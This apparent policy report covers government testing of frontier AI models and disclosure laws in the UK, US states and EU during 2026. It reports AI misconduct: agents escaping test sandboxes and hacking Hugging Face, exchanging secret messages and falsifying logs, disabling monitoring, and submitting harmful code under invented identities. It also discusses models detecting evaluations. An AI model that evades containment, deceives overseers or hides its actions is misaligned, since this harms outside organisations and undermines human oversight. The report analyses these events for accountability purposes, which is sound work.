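In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and the other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

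Ten attempts are too few to measure an improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would still produce a rise as large as the one from three to six almost one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had completed that range before.

These results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. UK AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. At the February rate, an official could infer little from a reassuring spring result about a model released in the autumn.

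In the most worrying test that summer, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in ten of 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to add harmful code to real open-source software, using invented identities to win a maintainer's approval. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The evaluators had enabled internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and they said the setup did not reflect commercial use (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

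The conditions that made the test informative also put people outside it at risk. Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. It tightened containment and monitoring and paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause was reasonable after a model had escaped from a test, but it meant outsiders would examine the company's models less for a time.

### What the two bodies publish

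UK AISI publishes results for named models, such as Mythos, and summaries of wider trends. In December 2025 it reported that the time its evaluators needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The evaluators could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* cites the same report's finding that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. Safeguards and dangerous abilities were both improving, and the report's figures don't show which was ahead. UK AISI has also released parts of its testing software for others to use.

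CAISI used to publish some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop issuing assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also told it to remove the May announcement of its agreements, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued inside the government.

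In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt in CAISI's publishing, but the center had still not resumed by November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

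Governments are justified in keeping some details of tests and briefings secret, because publishing them could help attackers. But UK AISI has shown that a government can publish success rates without publishing the attacks. When CAISI publishes nothing, a legislator cannot tell whether a model did well in testing or whether its developer fixed the problems evaluators found.

### How Britain lost and regained access

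In September 2026, UK AISI lost some of the access its work depends on. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, though comparable American organizations did get access. This was reportedly the first time a major model had been released without the institute getting it first. Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold several new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

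Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision on Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that it was connected to UK AISI's finding about Mythos 5 only weeks earlier. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which fits a general restriction better than retaliation. Around the same time, UK AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the American policy did not exclude the institute completely.

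Ticong reports that Anthropic's own testing found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had recorded the earlier model's misconduct, so it was well placed to check whether the improvement was real, but it had lost access and could not do so before the launch.

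Britain announced in October that it had regained access and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident about the arrangement but told Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology," one must be "clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

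Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", partly because UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued more broadly that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain. But if an American order forbade the developer to share the model, the developer could comply with both by not selling in Britain, so the law would be less useful.

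### Money, time and authority

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. Even if it had spent its whole budget on evaluations since August 2024, it would have had at most about $400,000 for each, including staff and computing power. Other agencies in TRAINS contribute people and equipment, so this figure understates what the government can bring to a test. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and describes itself as the world's largest government team in AI safety and security research.

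CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the post. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, becoming the third chief CAISI had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, so ruling them out would leave the government with few candidates.

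Government testers may also have little time. UK AISI spent about three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards, while the June 2026 executive order lets officials ask for a model up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. Thirty days may be enough to run an existing set of hacking tasks, but it is unlikely to allow many rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

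A longer test would also burden the developer more. White House advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. People who want testing to slow the race would welcome some delay, but officials who also want American companies to beat Chinese ones have a reason to keep tests short.

Some models recognize when they are being tested, and more money and time would not remove this problem. A model that behaves well because it detects an evaluation may behave differently with a customer. Success on a cyber range is still good evidence of ability, because a model cannot complete a 32-step attack by pretending. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have held back or the evaluators might have prompted it badly. Tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it follows its instructions, are the most vulnerable. In May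 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how such checks could deteriorate.

The evaluators also lack authority. Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing, so an administration can change its name, work and publications at will. The June order gave much of the power over hacking tests to the National Security Agency, which sets the classified standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers check its work. These centers do not depend on developers for money, and several already run the secure facilities that the tests require.

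### What companies get in return

Companies have several reasons to agree to voluntary tests. The most direct is free expert help. CAISI found a way into ChatGPT Agent before any criminal is known to have used it, and fixing the flaw probably cost much less than a public breach would have. Governments also know things that companies do not. Anthropic built a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, and uses it to detect misuse of Claude. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, so its competitors could benefit too.

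Testing also makes a company more credible. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* cites evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI as part of the company's record of keeping its promises. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" and listed greater adoption of AI among the results of its collaborations. Government testing may persuade customers to trust a product. Since CAISI stopped publishing, however, American companies have been able to advertise that the government tested a model without outsiders knowing how the model did. Companies now get credit mainly for taking part, so a developer with a poor result can claim as much credit as one with a good result.

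The remaining benefit is contact with officials. The Commerce Secretary has designated CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, so engineers who begin by discussing a vulnerability may later discuss the standards their company will have to meet. When OpenAI first promised early access, Schwartz suggested in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that the company would want an official stamp of approval before its competitors got one. Schwartz also warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the purpose of the testing.

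OpenAI has since become one of CAISI's main defenders, asking the administration to preserve the center's power and give it more resources. OpenAI argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, within a single national safety regime. A single regime would spare the company many different state rules. OpenAI might also prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could judge a model too risky and delay its release. But if OpenAI wanted only a lenient tester, it would have little reason to ask for more resources for CAISI, since more staff and computing power would help the center find problems it now misses.

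## What must companies disclose under American law?

Developers can legally decline government tests and meetings with officials, but state laws now require some filings. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law.

### Who must file in California

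SB 53 distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the law's computing threshold. Computing used for fine-tuning and other later work on an existing model counts towards that threshold, so a company can exceed it without training a model from scratch. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

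All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and must tell the state about serious incidents. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and file summaries of the risks from internal use. In AGORA's copy of the law, civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides a serious incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### What companies publish

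The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards then apply, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. Legislators left the content to the companies. California State Assembly staff wrote in their analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

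A large developer must comply with the framework it writes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This gives the company's promises legal force, which the White House pledges of 2023 lacked. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a court can more easily find a breach of a precise promise.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, listing basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model.

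A company must publish a report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore give a model to CAISI for evaluation, and let its own researchers use the model for months, before it must publish the report.

### What only officials see

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law doesn't require developers to send the full assessments.

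Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. The statute recognizes four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

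Deception doesn't count as a reportable incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Disclosure under SB 53 | Who receives it | When | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Always available, reviewed yearly | Passages the company redacts |
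| Changes to the framework, with a justification | Public | Within 30 days | Passages the company redacts |
| Transparency report | Public | At or before release | Passages the company redacts |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Usually every three months | All of it |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | All of it |
| Covered employee's warning | Attorney general, federal authority or management | Any time | All of it |
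| State reports on incidents and employees' warnings | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 2027 | Names and identifying details |

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, unless doing so would reveal what the redaction is meant to protect. Confidential filings are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government.

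SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The wording isn't limited to published documents, so the ban could apply to a private briefing in which a company plays down a danger. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees are the main check on what a company omits from its disclosures. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the warning helped cause the punishment,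 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

However, "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that a model has left its test environment might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if they report a violation of SB 53, but the protection is less certain if the company's conduct is dangerous but legal.

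The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. A leading developer would probably worry more about the investigation and publicity than the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the act into line with California's law.

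The amended act also has two tiers of duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, and developers must file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that legislators adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

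The two laws differ most in who administers them. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to write rules for the act and enforce it, while the state attorney general can seek penalties. The department could therefore require more detailed disclosures later without a new statute. The law also covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That wording could include a foreign developer whose model runs there, though collecting a penalty abroad would be difficult.

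In 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York, which ask companies to describe their use of outside assessors. Its Senate Bill 315 is the first American law to require companies to hire outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### California's first year

California has not yet published anything from the confidential filings. The first incident report is due in 2027 and will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) of CalMatters pointed out. There is no public record of whether a particular company filed its quarterly summaries on time.

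The state's official reporting system was not ready when the law took effect. In February 2026 the emergency office had still not released it and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She did not accuse a particular company of breaking the law. The committee held a further review on October 27, which the California State Assembly listed as *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

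Some of the uncertainty comes from unsettled questions about the law itself. In November the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a guide to implementing the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies supplying information and government checking it. So far the state has received information but has not shown that it can check what it receives. People who worked on the guide have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the emergency office, so both sides of the filing process now employ some of them.

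The largest enforcement case against a developer relied on laws older than SB 53. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance and seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. A case under SB 53 would have revealed more about that law's strength. Bonta sued even though the state has come to depend on the industry, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes. In 2026 California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

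Two days later, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework since 2023, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for legal requirements. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase refers to the Frontier Compliance Framework, breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may carry no penalty under this provision. The ban on misleading statements still applies, so Anthropic would risk violating it by claiming to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it.

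A company can defend keeping a separate legal text alongside its safety policy on the grounds that it might remove the policy's ambitious parts if everything in it became enforceable. Separate documents let the company keep promising more than the law demands. This defence is stronger if outsiders can follow changes to both.

According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), readers can't currently verify the changes Anthropic says it has made to its compliance framework. Anthropic issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, each with an itemized list of changes, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. Changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which has no legal force, are easier to check because the company has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2.

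Anthropic's marked-up copies are unusual. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' voluntary frameworks and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. The companies did not clearly identify 64% of the changes and did not mention 30% at all. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave these unidentified than changes that strengthened one. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

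SB 53 requires companies to justify material modifications to their frameworks, but not to list every change. A company can therefore explain why it rewrote its framework without saying which promises it removed. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well. This would take little extra work, since the people revising a document can record their changes as they go.

### Who disclosed the 2026 testing incidents?

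Events in the summer of 2026 tested the incident rules. Models under evaluation at several companies got out of their test environments and entered outside systems, and the public learned of this from victims, developers and reporters.

Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion that had lasted from July 9 to 13, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, a day after revealing that another unreleased model had escaped in a separate incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

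| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face told the public of an intrusion | No, it was the victim |
| July 20 and 21 | OpenAI told the public of two escapes, including the hack | No, according to the state |
| By late July | OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities, it says | No, according to the state |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic told the public of four incidents | Apparently not |
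| August and September | Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own | Apparently not |
| September | Reuters told the public of a May incident linked to OpenAI | Apparently not |
| By November 16 | OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 losses of control | No, but the state had served a subpoena |

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception category could plausibly have applied.

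The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception against the developer. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED appears to be wrong that the exclusion applies. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, later found that the agents had exchanged secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. That looks like deception the test was not meant to produce. California could still have concluded that it didn't show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute does not define. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, and would have been a good reason to look again.

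If the hack had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 5, 15 days after its announcement. The deadline could have been earlier, because the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May and the law doesn't define "discover". The outside investigators can't settle this, because they had agreed to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed the problems.

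Officials eventually got more information by asking for it. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena in October. The European Commission also made inquiries. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI said at the time of the subpoena that it had notified affected organizations and published its findings.

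Bonta's complaint disputes that those findings were complete. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, by November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told investigators of more than 80. Most of these may not have involved a break-in. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of withholding details of dozens of them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

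The gap of more than 50 incidents is the best available evidence of what voluntary disclosure misses. Some of the omitted cases may have been trivial, but OpenAI decided which ones the public heard about. Branch (2026) had complained in July, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, that developers generally make this choice themselves. New York's law probably wouldn't have changed this because it follows California's, though the state's financial regulator could write broader rules on incidents.

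### Does disclosure change competition?

Rivals can use the public documents to compare each other's danger thresholds, safeguards and test results. A company that sees a competitor drop a costly precaution may be tempted to drop it too. The documents reveal little about how to build a better model, because companies can redact trade secrets.

Internal use is more sensitive, because if a company revealed how much of its research its own models now do, competitors could estimate how soon its next model might arrive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures on a model's capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of each. Companies could make these disclosures publicly or file them privately. Confidential filing, as in California, keeps the information from rivals,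 but it leaves a small state office as the only outside reader.

Compliance takes the largest developers little time. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, and a company can publish its transparency report when it releases a model. Most of the big developers already had safety frameworks, so their extra work is largely legal review, quarterly filings, staff notices and procedures for reporting incidents. The law relies on disclosure rather than technical requirements or approval before release. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises this choice because it leaves companies room to experiment, but it also means the law does very little to slow the race between developers.

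The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to agree that disclosure won't determine how fast companies develop AI. In early September they jointly asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

Equal duties could still help by making disclosure less risky. A company that volunteers bad news invites lawsuits and worries customers, problems its competitors can avoid by staying silent. When every company must report the same events, a report no longer makes one company look unusually careless. SB 53 imposes this shared duty for incidents above its threshold, and anonymous state reports reduce the embarrassment further.

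The 2026 incidents fell below the threshold, so the companies that disclosed them had no such protection. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also used the company's openness against it, noting that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring. A lawyer reading the complaint might advise other developers to publish less about known dangers. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of misleading the public, and fuller disclosure would have weakened that charge.

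A lower reporting threshold would address part of this problem. If every developer had to report any unauthorized entry into an outside system, a company that reported one would no longer stand out for its honesty. Officials could also compare rates between companies, which they cannot do while each company chooses what to count. The emergency office would receive many more reports, some minor, and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

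Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged incidents within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, though SB 53 apparently didn't require them to. They may have looked for similar cases after the hack, or feared that a victim or reporter would expose them first. All of them disclosed before California sued OpenAI, so their disclosures that summer are weak evidence of what a developer would do after the next incident.

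## How do Europe, Britain, China and other states deal with developers?

California can demand documents about a frontier model, but not access to the model itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand both since August 2, 2026. Britain relies on developers to give access to their models voluntarily. In China, companies must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public.

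### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

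A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. For models already on the market then, enforcement starts only in August 2027, the trade news site PPC Land reports.

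The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of risks than California's law does. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation of people and harm to their fundamental rights. California's definition leaves out manipulation and fundamental rights. The Act also covers models that only help people carry out cyberattacks, which California's apparently does not.

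### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice on how to meet them. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, after developers lobbied over its wording. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that Meta declined to sign and that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed. Z.ai is also missing from the Commission's list. Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades have therefore accepted the safety chapter. The Commission has indicated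 that it may treat companies that have not signed more strictly.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies what signatories must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Each company must write a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and describes the protections it would need at each tier. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release a model.

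A company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so officials should have it at least about a week before release. They also receive a report on the model that includes the company's risk assessment and safeguards. California, by contrast, lets companies redact their frameworks and does not ask for forecasts.

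A company that revises its framework must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. This would address much of Zhu's complaint that American developers weaken promises without identifying the changes, but the changelog goes to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to reduce risks, and models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. European officials may therefore know more about a model than Californian officials do, even though European law guarantees the public less information than Californian law does.

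Signatories must report a suspected serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm BCLP also lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face hack, which California considered too minor for a mandatory report, might have been serious enough to report under this rule if the AI Act applied to it.

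Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may make companies more willing to report, although it wouldn't stop an American prosecutor from using the same facts.

### What Brussels can now enforce

The AI Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to correct a problem, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million, while California can fine a company of roughly that size up to $1 million per violation.

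A developer can face a fine just for refusing a request for information, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. The Act does not create a licensing system, so a developer can launch a model without approval, and the Commission would have to act against that particular model to restrict or recall it. Because the AI Office may have the company's framework for only a week before release, it will probably intervene more often after a launch than before one.

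A panel of 60 independent experts helps the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Anyone who works with a provider of AI models can use it, including an engineer who might not count as a "covered employee" in California. The office may still be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

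Concern about competitiveness has weakened other parts of the EU's AI Act more than its rules for general-purpose models. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. So far, the delay has helped companies that deploy AI more than the few that build frontier models.

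### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models left test environments and hacked other organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had convened the expert panel on October 9. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

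The Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organizations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Asking for the number of incidents is useful because California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only some of them. The Commission and California could compare OpenAI's answers to see whether it gave them different totals.

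In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Some outlets had already called the October requests for information an investigation, but as of December 5 the Commission had not announced a formal case or imposed a fine.

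The companies have a plausible legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the hacks. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That interpretation is awkward because the Act would cover a company's containment measures only after they had failed. The Commission may have a stronger argument under the duty to assess risks, which extends to risks that arise while a company is developing a model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include a test that unexpectedly reaches another company's servers, but no court has ruled on this.

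### Britain's missing law

British officials have no legal right to examine a frontier model. UK AISI tests models with the developers' consent, and other British regulators lack the power to test an AI system before release or block its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

The governing Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the party for not having introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had not introduced one by September 2026 either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a bill from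 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The government did not support it, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

British ministers have used the possibility of a law to pressure companies. In September, officials threatened to legislate and told developers that Britain expected full visibility of new models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The government has promised legislation for years without producing it, which gives companies less reason to fear the threat.

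Dependence on American goodwill may also affect British foreign policy. At the United Nations in September, Burnham did not join a proposal for global AI rules that Norway and Finland led and more than 20 countries supported. He presented his own plan as a way to bring such initiatives together. But Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who thought Britain should have joined, said the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because of the institute's special access to American models. If Jones is right, voluntary access leaves Britain less free to set rules that the US government dislikes.

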